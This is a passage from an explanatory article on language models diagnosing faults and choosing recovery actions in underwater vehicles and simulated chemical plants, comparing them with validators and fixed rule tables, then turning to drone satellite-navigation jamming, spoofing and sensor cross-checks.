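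3. The model returns a ranked list of possible causes and a mission file, which is a set of instructions that either continues the mission or aborts it.
4. A validator checks the file, mainly for correct syntax.
5. The simulated vehicle executes the mission.

The validator can reject a file that the vehicle couldn't read, but it can still accept a well-formed file containing an order to continue when the vehicle is uncontrollable. The decision whether to continue or abort therefore depends on the model.

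Calling the model only after an anomaly saves power, since even a small model on an onboard computer can more than double the idle power consumption of a low-power vehicle like Tethys. But the model is still slow to answer. On a desktop graphics card, the median response time was about 45 seconds for the fastest local model and 250 seconds for the slowest. In 250 seconds, a vehicle cruising at 1.13 m/s with its nose 30 degrees down would sink about 140 m. The researchers recommend that the ordinary control software put the vehicle in a safe state while the model works.

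### What the 480 trials found

The researchers tested gpt-5.5, a large commercial model, and three models that can run locally: gemma4:12b, gpt-oss:20b and nemotron-nano-12b-v2. They tested each model on two sizes of shift, in two flight phases, with three levels of guidance in the prompt. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 480 trials.

The fullest prompt included equations and safety guidance. The middle one left out the equations and most of the subsystem detail, and the shortest kept only the essentials. A diagnosis counted as correct if a shift in mass, or something physically equivalent, was among the model's top three causes. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the scoring. Each percentage below is based on 40 trials, combining both fault sizes and both phases.

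| Model | Top three, full prompt | Top three, middle prompt | Top three, short prompt | Ranked first, across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 85% | 90% | 85% | 43–75% |
| nemotron | 78% | 68% | 60% | 20–30% |
| gemma4 | 42% | 30% | 38% | 8–13% |
| gpt-oss | 10% | 28% | 25% | 0–5% |

The differences between models are large, but the effect of the prompt is less clear because the confidence intervals for the three prompts overlap within each model. gpt-5.5 ranked the right cause first in 43% of trials with the short prompt, compared with 75% with the full prompt, so the short prompt may have made it harder for the model to settle on one cause.

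A separate program scored the decision to continue or abort against the physics. Each of these percentages is based on 30 trials, pooled across the three prompts.

| Model | 0.5 cm, cruise (continue) | 0.5 cm, descent (continue) | 5 cm, cruise (abort) | 5 cm, descent (abort) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 93% | 90% | 100% | 33% | 79% |
| gpt-oss | 53% | 27% | 93% | 80% | 63% |
| gemma4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
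| nemotron | 3% | 7% | 97% | 83% | 48% |
| Always abort | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last row shows a rule that always aborts. It scores 50% because half the faults were severe. Gemma4 made the same decisions as this rule. Nemotron was the best local model at diagnosis, but it made 57 correct decisions out of 120, three fewer than the rule. That gap is too small to show that Nemotron is worse than the rule at deciding what to do, but its good diagnoses gave it no advantage.

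Averages also count all mistakes as equally bad. Gpt-5.5 missed 20 necessary aborts and ordered 5 needless ones, whereas the rule would have missed none and ordered 60 needless ones. With this mix of faults, the rule would therefore be better than gpt-5.5 if a missed abort were more than 2.75 times as bad as a needless one. That is probably true in open water, because a missed abort could lose the vehicle and a needless one may waste only a day at sea. The rule looks much worse under an ice shelf, where an abort could itself lose the vehicle.

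### Why a correct diagnosis wasn't enough

In all four conditions, the correct diagnosis was that mass had moved forward, but the correct decision depended on how far it had moved and how much control the elevator had left. A model could therefore identify the cause and still make the wrong choice. It could also correctly choose to abort without correctly diagnosing the fault, as gemma4 did.

Gpt-5.5 must have listed the true cause in its top three and still continued in at least four severe descents. It failed to abort in 20 of the severe descents, but it left the true cause out of its top three in only 16 of all its trials. Even if all 16 misdiagnoses were among those 20 descents, four would remain.

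The local models' reasoning may explain the gap. Nemotron made substantial use of the material on stability in 94% of its trials, compared with 62% for gpt-oss. But gpt-oss weighed the risks of continuing and aborting in 90% of its trials, compared with 15% for nemotron. Gpt-oss also used more equations, though often after it had attributed the fault to the elevator, so they didn't help it find the cause. Gemma4 sometimes reported that the elevator wasn't following its commands when the readings showed it was.

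These patterns fit the results, but the results come from only a few models, which differ in many other ways. The researchers couldn't see gpt-5.5's reasoning, and they had turned off gemma4's reasoning mode because it sometimes never finished, so they could analyse only both models' final answers. They conclude that reading the sensor data, diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do can each fail separately, and that tests should score diagnosis and decision separately.

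### How the descent hid the fault

GPT-5.5 aborted in every severe fault during cruise but in only a third of those during descent. In cruise, the vehicle should stay level at a constant depth, so a persistent nose-down pitch is easy to notice. In descent, the vehicle should already be nose-down and getting deeper, so the fault only makes the dive steeper and faster than planned.

If a fault steepens a planned 20-degree descent at 1.45 m/s to 30 degrees, the vehicle's depth increases at 0.73 m/s instead of 0.50. At cruising speed, the same 30-degree pitch would increase depth at 0.57 m/s when depth should be constant. The elevator was also closer to counteracting the fault in descent, with an authority ratio of 1.25 compared with 2.08 in cruise, so the masking may not explain the whole difference.

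Nemotron and gpt-oss mostly aborted whatever the size of the fault. Aborting was correct when the fault was severe, so their higher scores in those descents aren't evidence that they recognized severe faults despite the masking. Nemotron aborted in 25 of the 30 descents with a severe fault and 28 of the 30 with a small one. gpt-oss aborted in 24 of the severe descents and 22 of those with a small fault.

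The researchers want the ordinary control software to calculate indicators such as remaining control authority and whether an actuator has reached its limit, and to check critical decisions itself. Based on the physics, a simple rule that aborts when the elevator stays at its limit without correcting the pitch should get all four cases right. In both severe cases the elevator reaches its limit and the nose stays too low, while in both mild cases the elevator stays well within its limit. The study didn't test such a rule, so its results don't show that a language model beats a well-chosen rule on this fault. A model would be more useful for faults that nobody had thought to write a rule for, but SPAR's reported results so far cover only one kind of fault. The ten repeats show how much a model's answers vary but don't test how well it handles other faults.

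### Using the model only for diagnosis

Celi and colleagues, who work at a NATO maritime research centre, argue that current language models are most useful for helping operators interpret faults, and that abort logic should stay in conventional software. They draw on experience of sea trials, where much of the effort goes into working out which subsystem changed first. Nemotron's ranked lists include the true cause two times out of three, so they could help an engineer who can check each possibility.

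*A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (Buchholz, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes AURA, a system from Heriot-Watt University that runs a simulated copy of the vehicle alongside the real one and gives both the same commands. When the two diverge by more than a statistical threshold, one language model describes the difference and a larger one discusses possible causes with the operator, but neither model can command the vehicle.

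AURA stores each diagnosis that the operator confirms. The first time a compass reads 35 degrees instead of 2, the system's description might include only the two numbers. Once an operator has traced such an error to magnetic interference, the system can suggest that cause next time. But AURA is designed for remotely operated vehicles, which have a person at the controls, and no operator would be available to discuss a fault on an AUV that is out of contact.

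### LASSA: checking the model's route before the vehicle follows it

LASSA gives the language model more authority than AURA does and checks its proposals more thoroughly than SPAR's validator does. Chen, Tang and colleagues tested LASSA in a lake on a 1.83 m long vehicle with a missing rudder (*LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, 2026).

The software checks the vehicle ten times a second. It raises a fault flag if, for five checks in a row, the vehicle is more than 3 m off its route, its heading error is too large or a sensor reports a rudder fault. The language model then proposes a new turning radius, speed and set of waypoints. Before the vehicle receives them, a program called the solver makes three checks:

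1. **Boundary:** every waypoint and sampled point on a turn must be a safe distance from the shore.
2. **Speed:** the speed must be within the vehicle's limits, and the turn mustn't need more sideways force than the rudder can provide. At speed *u*, this means a radius of at least $u^2/a_{\max}$, where $a_{\max}$ is the greatest sideways acceleration available.
3. **Turning radius:** the radius must be no smaller than the damaged vehicle can manage.

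The solver estimates the last limit as

$$R_{\min} = \frac{L}{2\sin\delta_{\text{eff}}},$$

where *L* is the vehicle's length and $\delta_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective rudder angle it has left. If a proposal fails, the software tells the model which checks it failed and asks for another. After a set number of failures, the vehicle falls back to holding its last valid heading at minimum speed. This gives it more time but isn't a stable safe mode, because on a lake any fixed heading eventually leads to the shore.

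#### One normal run and one with a fault

Chen and colleagues report two lake runs, one with the vehicle intact and one with its lower rudder removed before launch. In the second run, the initial route had a turning radius of 4 m at 2 knots. The damaged vehicle needed about 10 m, and the researchers chose a turn it could not make in order to trigger the fault flag. The language model proposed a 12 m radius at 1 knot, which requires a twelfth of the sideways acceleration. The proposal passed all three checks on the first attempt, and the vehicle completed its mission.

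This experiment shows that the parts can work together on a real vehicle. It is weaker evidence that the model can handle unforeseen faults, because the solver's 10 m limit depended on turning trials run beforehand. For a fault nobody had tested, the solver would need another way to find the limit. The prompt is also designed to include the solver's limits, so the model may have needed only to choose a radius somewhat above a limit it had already been given. A fixed rule that added 20% to the known minimum would have given the same 12 m.

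The intact run raised no false alarm, but the vehicle strayed up to 2.8 m from its route, 20 cm short of the threshold. Its satellite positioning was accurate only to within about 10 m. As with the delivery drone's receiver, an error lasting several seconds would persist through all five checks, which span half a second.

In the lake trial, the vehicle also stayed within 30 cm of the surface, in still water with full wireless coverage, and the language model ran on a computer on shore. The trial therefore didn't test LASSA without communications, which is the situation it is meant for.

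#### Three simulated faults

The team tested three other problems only in simulation: locked steering, a sideways current and a faulty Doppler velocity log (a sensor that measures the vehicle's speed using sound). In the current, the vehicle drifted 10 m off course in about 34 seconds. The model then planned a new route and added a constant rudder correction of about 11.5 degrees, and the vehicle reached its target. For the faulty sensor, the model set the navigation software to rely less on the velocity log and more on satellite positioning, which cut the peak sideways error from about 3.3 m to 0.8 m.

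These responses are more inventive than choosing a wider turn, but the solver's three checks don't cover rudder corrections or sensor weights. The software checked only that the new values were within permitted ranges (and, for the sensor weights, that they were mathematically valid), so a value could pass and still be wrong for the fault. Relying more on satellite positioning also wouldn't help a submerged vehicle like Tethys, which has to surface to get a satellite fix.

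#### What passing once can establish

A route that passes the solver's checks fits the limits the solver was given. But those limits may be wrong, the model may have misdiagnosed the fault, or surfacing and waiting for recovery may be better than continuing. In SPAR's severe descents, many of gpt-5.5's mistakes were decisions to continue at all, rather than errors in the details of a route.

A single successful run is also weak evidence of how often the system would succeed again, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95% (at 95% confidence). To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, the team would need 29 successes in a row under comparable conditions. If the SPAR researchers had tested gpt-5.5 only once in a severe descent, they would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing it abort correctly.

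## A simulated chemical plant: testing the model, the checks and a fixed rule table

An underwater vehicle in open water can end its mission by surfacing, but a chemical plant that shuts down has to be started again, which is among the most dangerous work its operators do. CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, cites an industry finding that safety incidents happen five times more often during start-up than during normal operation. Operators have to establish stable flows, levels, temperatures and pressures in large equipment while running many of the automatic systems by hand (CSB, 2005). Three start-up accidents that the agency had investigated since 1998 killed 22 people and injured more than 170. A needless shutdown therefore loses production and also exposes people to the risks of a restart.

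Pausing partway can also be unsafe. In February 2015, a fault at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, put a catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, into a standby mode called "safe park". The unit automatically stopped its feed, injected steam, closed the valves that control catalyst flow and shut off its main air blower, according to Marsh's *Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2023). One of those valves was a safety-critical device in normal operation, but it couldn't keep air and hydrocarbons apart in safe park, according to CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Explosion*. Hydrocarbons reached the air side of the unit and exploded, injuring four people. The refinery had no operating procedure for safe park, and CSB found that it was running the unit without safe limits set in advance.

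### Between normal control and emergency shutdown

Ordinary control loops hold each flow, level, temperature and pressure near a target value, called its setpoint. If a reading crosses a hard limit, interlocks shut the plant down, which is called a trip. Operators handle most of what happens between normal control and a trip. They read the alarms, work out the cause, and change setpoints, cut production or switch on extra controls. A production cut is a degraded mode, and a stable low-rate standby is the nearest thing a running plant has to a safe mode.

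In a chemical plant, dozens of alarms can sound in quick succession and overwhelm the operators, who work from noisy evidence and whose expertise varies from shift to shift (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026, *From Detection to Action*). But operators often have hours to respond, so waiting a minute for a language model's answer is less of a problem than it would be on a drone.

### Finding a path through a state machine

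Part of the operators' job is to find a permitted route from a faulty state back to normal. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this on randomly generated state machines, 20 in each of ten sizes. The smallest had four states and four permitted moves, and the largest had 25 states and 300 moves.

Their method is easier to follow on an invented example, a unit whose main pump has failed:

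| Current state | Permitted next states |
|---|---|
| Pump failed | Feed closed |
| Feed closed | Bypass open, Draining |
| Draining | Feed closed |
| Bypass open | Reduced flow |
| Reduced flow | Normal |

1. The model proposes Pump failed → Bypass open → Reduced flow → Normal.
2. A checking program follows the path one move at a time. It rejects the path at the first move, because only Feed closed may follow Pump failed.
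3. The software adds this failure to the prompt and asks again.
4. The model proposes Pump failed → Feed closed → Bypass open → Reduced flow → Normal. Every move is in the table, so the checker accepts the path.

Vyas and Mercangöz allowed up to five retries. These are the averages over the ten sizes:

| Model | Valid path at the first attempt | Valid path within five retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
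| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 100% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (3B) | 53% | 61% |

GPT-4o averaged at most 0.25 retries per machine, even at the largest size. LLaMA averaged 3.6 retries on the largest machines but solved only 30% of them. Most retries led back to a path that had already failed, although the new prompt told the model to avoid it.

These results show that a checker and a few retries can make a fairly reliable model very reliable at following rules, but not that the task needs a language model. A standard search program, which tries every one-move path, then every two-move path and so on, would find the shortest valid path every time.

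The checker also uses no information about the plant beyond the table. If the bypass pipe were blocked and nobody had recorded it, the path above would still pass. The models can't be relied on to fill that gap. When Vyas and Mercangöz had models control a pair of small heaters, one model predicted that a heater would warm by 3.7 degrees over 27 seconds, when the heat equations gave 0.5. Even the best model's average error in simulation was about three times that of a standard feedback controller.

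### Checking the physics as well as the path

The 2026 follow-up therefore adds a simulator. Its software passes the identified fault to the language model, which chooses a recovery path and the valves, pumps or setpoints to carry it out. The simulator runs the proposal with the fault present, and fixed checks reject it if it breaks an interlock or an operating limit, or takes too long. After too many rejections, a fallback takes over.

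In one test, deposits build up in a reactor's cooling system, and the temperature keeps rising even with the cooling valve fully open. The model lowers the setpoint for the incoming flow, so the reaction gives off less heat and the reactor can keep running at a lower rate. The ordinary control loops wouldn't have switched to this degraded mode, because they are designed to hold the flow where it was.

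Vyas and colleagues ran each fault ten times with each of two small OpenAI models, on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor.

| Unit | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit, five faults | 50 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Reactor, three faults | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

A reactor run counts as a failure if the fallback takes over, even if the reactor keeps running. The figures therefore measure how often the model found the answer, and the plant may have stayed safe more often than that.

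Retries helped less here than on the random machines. With a worn pump, GPT-4o-mini needed correcting in nine runs out of ten and succeeded in four of those nine. It chose all the right equipment but also kept switching on the worn pump. With a cooling valve stuck nearly closed, it needed correcting in six runs and recovered in none of them, whereas GPT-4.1-mini succeeded every time after about two retries. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can correct a passing error but not a systematic one. They also note that the simulator can test a remedy only against faults that somebody has modelled.

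### The Tennessee Eastman plant

Both these systems start from a fault the software has already identified. In a study from August 2026, the language model also has to find the cause, and it supervises a whole simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, which engineers have used to compare control methods since 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper (a column that purifies the product), with 41 measurements and 12 valves and other actuators. It shuts down automatically if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kPa or its temperature reaches 175 °C, or if any of three vessels gets too full or too empty.

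The study compared two conventional ways of running the plant. The baseline has only the ordinary control loops. The engineered controller adds composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants entering the reactor, and override loops, which step in when the plant nears a limit. The language model supervises the baseline plant, but it can switch on the trims or the overrides if the plant appears to need them.

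The author wrote 13 scenarios and ran each with three patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes of 48 simulated hours each. In five scenarios, the baseline works and the right response is to leave the plant alone. In five others, such as an imbalance between the reactants, the baseline always trips on reactor pressure. The remaining three change the required composition of the product, known as its grade, and the baseline can't track the change.

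#### What the model receives and may do

The software calls the model when a new alarm sounds and otherwise every 2 hours, up to 12 times per episode. The regular calls alone would use up this limit halfway through the episode. Each time, the software sends the model a summary instead of raw data. The summary lists the active alarms, recent trends, valves that have reached their limits, any mismatch between what enters and leaves the plant, and the model's recent actions. It also includes a forecast of what will happen if nothing changes.

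For each hard limit, the summary gives the remaining margin and the time until the plant would reach the limit at the current trend. If the trend is smaller than its statistical error, the summary lists the reading as stable, which should reduce false alarms.

The model names a cause from a list of 12 options and chooses exactly one action:

- change one of nine setpoints, within fixed ranges and step sizes
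- switch on the composition trims or the override loops
- start a prepared procedure, such as a 25% or 50% production cut, a step to lower the pressure or a move to the lowest stable rate
- do nothing
- order a controlled shutdown

It can't move a valve directly. It also can't switch the trims or overrides off again during the episode.

#### One decision, from alarm to action

The pressures in this example are illustrative, but the rules are the study's own.

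1. An alarm sounds with the reactor at 2,880 kPa and the pressure rising by 40 kPa an hour. The summary shows a margin of 120 kPa and 3 hours to the limit.
2. The model diagnoses a change in the composition of the feed. It asks a simulator what would happen if it switched on the trims, then proposes that action.
3. The validator's static checks confirm that the action is on the permitted list and within the episode's allowance. For a setpoint change, they would also check its range, its size and the time since the last change.
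4. The validator simulates the next 6 hours twice, once with the trims on and once with nothing changed. It rejects the trims if they cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid, or bring a trip forward by more than 6 minutes. It also rejects them if they cut the pressure or temperature margin below a set floor by more than doing nothing would.
5. The trims pass and take effect after a simulated delay of 3 minutes. The next summary will compare the predicted effect with the actual one.

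If the validator had rejected the proposal, the model would have received the reasons and one chance to revise it. In one episode with this kind of fault, the main model switched on the trims, cut production and then adjusted the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under the baseline it tripped after about 6 hours.

### What counted as success

An episode succeeds if the plant doesn't trip within 48 hours and the model never orders a shutdown. If τ is the time of the first trip, the score is

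$$S = \mathbf{1}[\tau > 48\text{ h}]\times\mathbf{1}[\text{no shutdown ordered}],$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Counting a shutdown as a failure stops a supervisor from scoring well by always taking the most cautious option. But the score ignores production and product quality, so a plant that makes the wrong grade for two days still succeeds.

The author tested three models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

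| Supervisor | Successful episodes, of 39 | Proposals that failed the static checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 24 | – |
| Engineered controller | 39 | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 39 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 27 |

Before running any language model, the author adjusted the severity of the faults until the baseline tripped in all 15 safety-critical episodes and the engineered controller in none. The scores of 24 and 39 in the first two rows therefore reflect that tuning. The finding is that language models never trained for this plant matched the engineered controller or came close to it. The difference between 37 and 39 is too small to rank the models.

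### Three trips

In the run that tripped under Sonnet-5 at low effort, the reactants were out of balance while the plant was running at a high rate, but the model wrongly blamed a sticking valve. The stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. On the same scenario with the same noise, Sonnet-5 at high effort identified the imbalance, switched on the trims and cut production in stages, and the plant kept running. This single matched pair suggests that extra reasoning helps with diagnosis, but it doesn't measure by how much.

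GLM-5.2 caused one trip by responding to random variation in the feed composition, a fault the baseline handled without help. Nothing was near a limit when the model diagnosed several faults at once. It switched on the overrides and trims, cut production and moved setpoints until the liquid level in the stripper fell too low at 16.5 hours.

In GLM-5.2's other failed episode, the model correctly identified a composition problem and switched on the trims, but later wrongly concluded that the plant had lost a feed. The setpoint changes meant to correct the supposed loss overfilled the stripper.

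#### How permitted actions added up to a trip

The validator had approved every action that led to these trips. Each action was acceptable by itself, but in GLM-5.2's two episodes the damage built up over a long sequence of them.

For example, the plant trips if the stripper holds less than 1 m³. Suppose it holds 4.5 m³, and an action would make it lose 0.5 m³ an hour. It would reach the limit after 7 hours, so a 6-hour simulation shows no trip and the validator accepts the action. Two hours later, the trip is 5 hours away if the model does nothing more. Since the validator compares each new proposal with doing nothing, it will now accept actions that fail to prevent the trip, as long as they don't bring it forward by more than 6 minutes.

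The validator's margin floors may also have left a gap, because they cover pressure and temperature but not levels, and all three trips came from the level in the stripper. Another reason, according to the author, is that the simulator has no information about the real disturbance, so it can predict that a harmful action is safe.

The author suggests checking the plant's whole trajectory instead of one action at a time. Black-Box Simplex does something similar for vehicles by requiring each plan to end in a safe state. The plant's simulation, however, stops after 6 hours even if the plant hasn't settled.

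### Removing the validator

The author ran the main model, Sonnet-5 at high effort, without the validator's simulation and then with no validator, to find out how much of the success came from the checks. The model succeeded in all 39 episodes both times. The author concludes that the model made the good decisions without relying on the validator, which is a separate layer of protection.

That is a fair reading for this model, but 39 out of 39 is weaker evidence than it looks. With the full validator, the simulation never rejected a proposal, and the static checks rejected three, all at or just past a limit. Apart from random variation in the model's answers, removing the validator could therefore make a difference only in those three episodes. The plant stayed within its limits in all three when the original proposal went ahead.

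Two other protections remained. The model had to choose from the short list of actions, and it could use the simulator to predict what an action would do. The author didn't repeat the test with GLM-5.2, which had nine times as many proposals rejected.

Validators have had to catch many more errors in other experiments. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) tested language models on five simulated industrial scenarios, three of them based on the Tennessee Eastman process. The models proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of runs, depending on the scenario. Fixed checks caught every proposal that was on a list of forbidden actions or didn't fit the plant's piping diagram, for example by naming nonexistent equipment. The two results are compatible, because having a model choose from a short menu prevents some of the errors that Schall's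 checks have to catch, such as naming a valve that doesn't exist. Schall's perfect detection rate also covers only the kinds of error that the checks were built to find.

### A rule table with the same information

The Tennessee Eastman study compared the models with a fixed rule table that received the same summary and could take the same actions. Its rules, taken from ordinary alarm practice, were to cut production when the pressure was critical, switch on the extra controls when alarms persisted, and adjust the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. The author wrote the rules before the main tests and didn't tune them to individual scenarios.

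The rule table kept the plant within its limits as successfully as the main model did. The safety-critical scenarios could be solved by switching on controls that the baseline had left off, which a supervisor can do without knowing the cause of the fault. The underwater trials showed the same gap between diagnosing a fault and deciding how to respond.

The model correctly named the cause in all 15 safety-critical episodes, compared with 2 of 15 for the rule table. The author accepts that this is the contribution of reasoning that the study demonstrates. Naming the cause could matter a great deal on a real plant, where cutting production allows more time but somebody still has to find and repair the fault.

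The scoring was generous, though, because a diagnosis counted as correct if any of the model's answers during the episode matched one of up to two accepted causes. With one accepted cause and 12 calls, a program guessing at random from the list of 12 causes would be right at least once in about 65% of episodes. Luck can't explain 15 out of 15, but an operator would want to know which of the model's answers to believe. The models' final diagnoses were correct less often than these figures suggest, and GLM-5.2 caused a trip by abandoning a correct diagnosis.

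These results suggest using fixed rules to choose actions and the model to explain them, though the author didn't test this arrangement. Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) propose a similar one in *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*. Each of their language-model agents manages one variable and logs its reasons, while fixed priority rules settle every conflict between limits, whatever the models output. They tested it on the ventilation of a dairy barn, a much simpler system than a chemical plant.

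### Intervening when nothing was wrong

The models had instructions not to intervene when a disturbance would correct itself, but across the four configurations combined, they intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes that needed no action. Only one of those interventions led to a trip.

The author takes this as evidence that unnecessary action is usually harmless, but the study's measure counts only trips and shutdowns, and a needless production cut still costs money. The author also says that the main model cut production more than the engineered controller did, and suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the plant is safe.

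Needless action matters more on a real plant than in this test, because serious faults are rarer there. In the study, 5 of the 13 scenarios were safety-critical. Suppose a supervisor prevents nearly every trip the baseline would have had, but causes a trip in one of every 60 disturbances that needed no action. It would cause more trips than it prevented if fewer than about one disturbance in 60 was serious. The 1-in-60 rate is unreliable because it comes from a single trip, and Sonnet-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused no trips of this kind. But the calculation shows why a supervisor needs testing on many uneventful days as well as on emergencies.

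### One missing number in the summary

In one scenario, the operators asked for the product's grade to fall from 54 to 40 mol% (the percentage of molecules of a given kind). The main model did nothing in any of the three episodes. The grade settled 13.6 points from its target, no better than under the baseline, but all three still counted as successes.

The summary showed how far the plant was from its safety limits but not how far the product's grade was from its target. When the author added the distance from the target, the model switched on the trims and cut production in stages, and the grade came within 0.2 points of the target. Across all nine episodes with a grade change, the average error fell from 4.8 points to 0.3, and the safety results didn't change.

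The model could already respond correctly, but its input had lacked a cue to do so. In a similar scenario, where a disturbance accompanied the same grade change, it had switched on the trims without the extra number, probably because the disturbance produced other symptoms. The extra number came from a simple subtraction, but the author added it only after seeing the model fail. An engineer writing a summary for a new plant would have to work out beforehand which comparisons to include.

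### How far the results reach

The author makes two broad claims. One is that the results contradict the view that language models are too erratic to use in or above a safety-critical control loop. The other is that a general-purpose model can now manage abnormal situations in a running plant without a person involved.

The evidence for reliability is limited. Even if the 39 episodes were independent, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 7% (at 95% confidence). They aren't independent, because each scenario appears three times with different noise. Counting the 13 scenarios instead raises the limit to 21%, and counting only the five safety-critical ones raises it to 45%. A real plant would need a far lower failure rate than any of these.

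The claim about working without a person also needs qualifying. The author didn't compare the models with human operators, so we can't tell from the study whether a model does the job as well as they do. All the tests were simulated, and the plant was paused while a cloud service produced each answer. None of the simulated faults involved false sensor readings.

It is also unclear how well the method would transfer to another plant. The author separated the general instructions from the plant description so that engineers could replace the description, but tested only one process. Researchers often use that process, the Tennessee Eastman process, so the models' training data probably included accounts of its faults and remedies, an advantage the models wouldn't have with an unfamiliar plant.

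The study is a preprint by one author, who works for a chemical company and declares no outside funding or competing interests. The author has published the test software and prompts, so other researchers can repeat the work and add harder cases.

In every safety-critical scenario here, engineers had already built the controls that solved the problem, and the supervisor only had to switch them on. The author acknowledges that a fault that those controls could not correct would be a harder test of the model's reasoning. It would also be a better test of whether a model's diagnosis can lead to an action that the rule table would have missed.

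## False evidence: faulty sensors, spoofing and misleading text

In the simulated chemical plant, sensor readings were noisy but never false. Real sensors break, ice over or drift, and an attacker can feed them false signals. False evidence can hide a real fault, so that the machine stays in normal mode when it should switch, or imitate a fault, so that it switches needlessly, possibly into the mode an attacker wanted.

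### Interfering with a drone's satellite navigation

Satellite signals are easy to interfere with because they are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Jamming drowns them out with noise, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) warns that even a modest transmitter can do this over a wide area. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver computes a wrong position. Harvard's Belfer Center reports that Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for over a thousand commercial vessels on one day in March 2026.

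*A Survey of Security in UAVs and FANETs* (2023) describes a drone crash during a test flight in South Korea that was blamed on a jammer, thought to be near the test area, cutting off the drone's satellite signal. The drone hit its ground station, killing an engineer and injuring two remote pilots. The survey also credits the University of Texas with the first demonstration of spoofing a drone, in 2012.

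The danger of losing the satellite signal depends on how the autopilot responds. PX4's *GNSS-Degraded & Denied Flight ("Dead-Reckoning" Mode)* explains that, by default, the position estimator resets if it loses the satellites and has no other source of position. This can trigger a failsafe that stops the mission and switches the drone to a mode that needs no global position. With an experimental setting, the autopilot instead ignores unreliable satellite data and continues the mission using other sensors, such as a ground-tracking camera. The drone still needs a good satellite signal before take-off, and it may jerk when the signal returns because its position estimate has drifted.

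ArduPilot's response depends on the current mode. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, if a pilot is flying by hand in a mode that doesn't need GPS, the failsafe only blocks switching to an autonomous mode until the problem clears. In an autonomous mode that needs GPS, the autopilot takes a preset action. By default it lands, according to DroneXL's *GPS-Denied Drone Flight*.

These responses help when the signal is missing or obviously wrong, but a carefully spoofed signal is present and looks plausible. If a false signal moves the delivery drone's reported position by 1 cm a second, no single reading looks unusual. After ten minutes the drone is 6 m from where its software places it and is still in normal mode.

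### When safe mode serves the attacker

*Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (2018) points out that an attacker could steal a drone's payload without taking control of the drone, by cutting its communications and waiting for its failsafe to land it. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, give a similar warning about drones that land as soon as they detect an attack. The other usual fallbacks also have weaknesses. Hovering exposes the drone to further interference, and returning home needs the satellite signal that the attacker is jamming.

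This changes the relative costs of needless and missed switches. The delivery drone's 4.8% threshold assumed a cost of 5 for a needless return and 100 for a crash. If a needless landing would hand the drone and its parcel to a thief, it might cost 40 instead, which would raise the threshold to 40/140, or about 29%. Persistence filters don't help much, because an attacker can keep up the interference for longer than the filter's delay.

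Ignoring the alarm would be no better, since the next one might be real. A safer design gives the drone a protective mode that doesn't depend on the suspect sensor or take the drone where the attacker wants it. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes an attack that makes a drone descend. Without a defence the drone would land, but a recovery controller returns it to a safe altitude.

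### Comparing sensors with each other

The original MCAS acted on one angle-of-attack sensor, so it could not check that sensor's reading against another. With three sensors, a supervisor can take a majority vote. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, two or more are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time. But if one error in ten affects all three sensors together, the majority is wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often.

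When a single cause makes several redundant sensors fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure. On the Air France aircraft, ice blocked several speed probes at once. A spoofer causes this kind of failure deliberately by sending the same false signal to every satellite receiver on a drone. PX4's check for two receivers that differ by more than 5 m would not detect this. Useful redundancy therefore comes from sensors that work on different principles, such as a satellite receiver, a camera and a barometer.

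Comparing the reported positions of several drones can fail in the same way. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulates an attack that shifts the reported positions of a whole group together, so the distances between the drones still look right. The position error reached 3.6 m when the shift grew by 1 cm a second for 400 seconds. Giving some of the drones their own absolute position reference kept those drones within about 0.45 m of their true positions. It kept the rest, which measured their distances to other drones, within about 0.56 m.

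### Comparing sensors with physics

A drone must accelerate to move 20 m suddenly, so if its satellite position jumps but its accelerometers measure no acceleration, ArduPilot treats its position estimate as less reliable. On QuadPlanes, which are fixed-wing aircraft with extra rotors for vertical flight, ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* triggers when the uncertainty of any two of position, velocity and compass heading stays above a threshold for one second.

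Slow attacks need a check with a longer memory. One common method adds up small discrepancies over time. If *rₜ* is the residual at check *t* and *b* is an allowance for ordinary error, the software computes

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + r_t - b)$$

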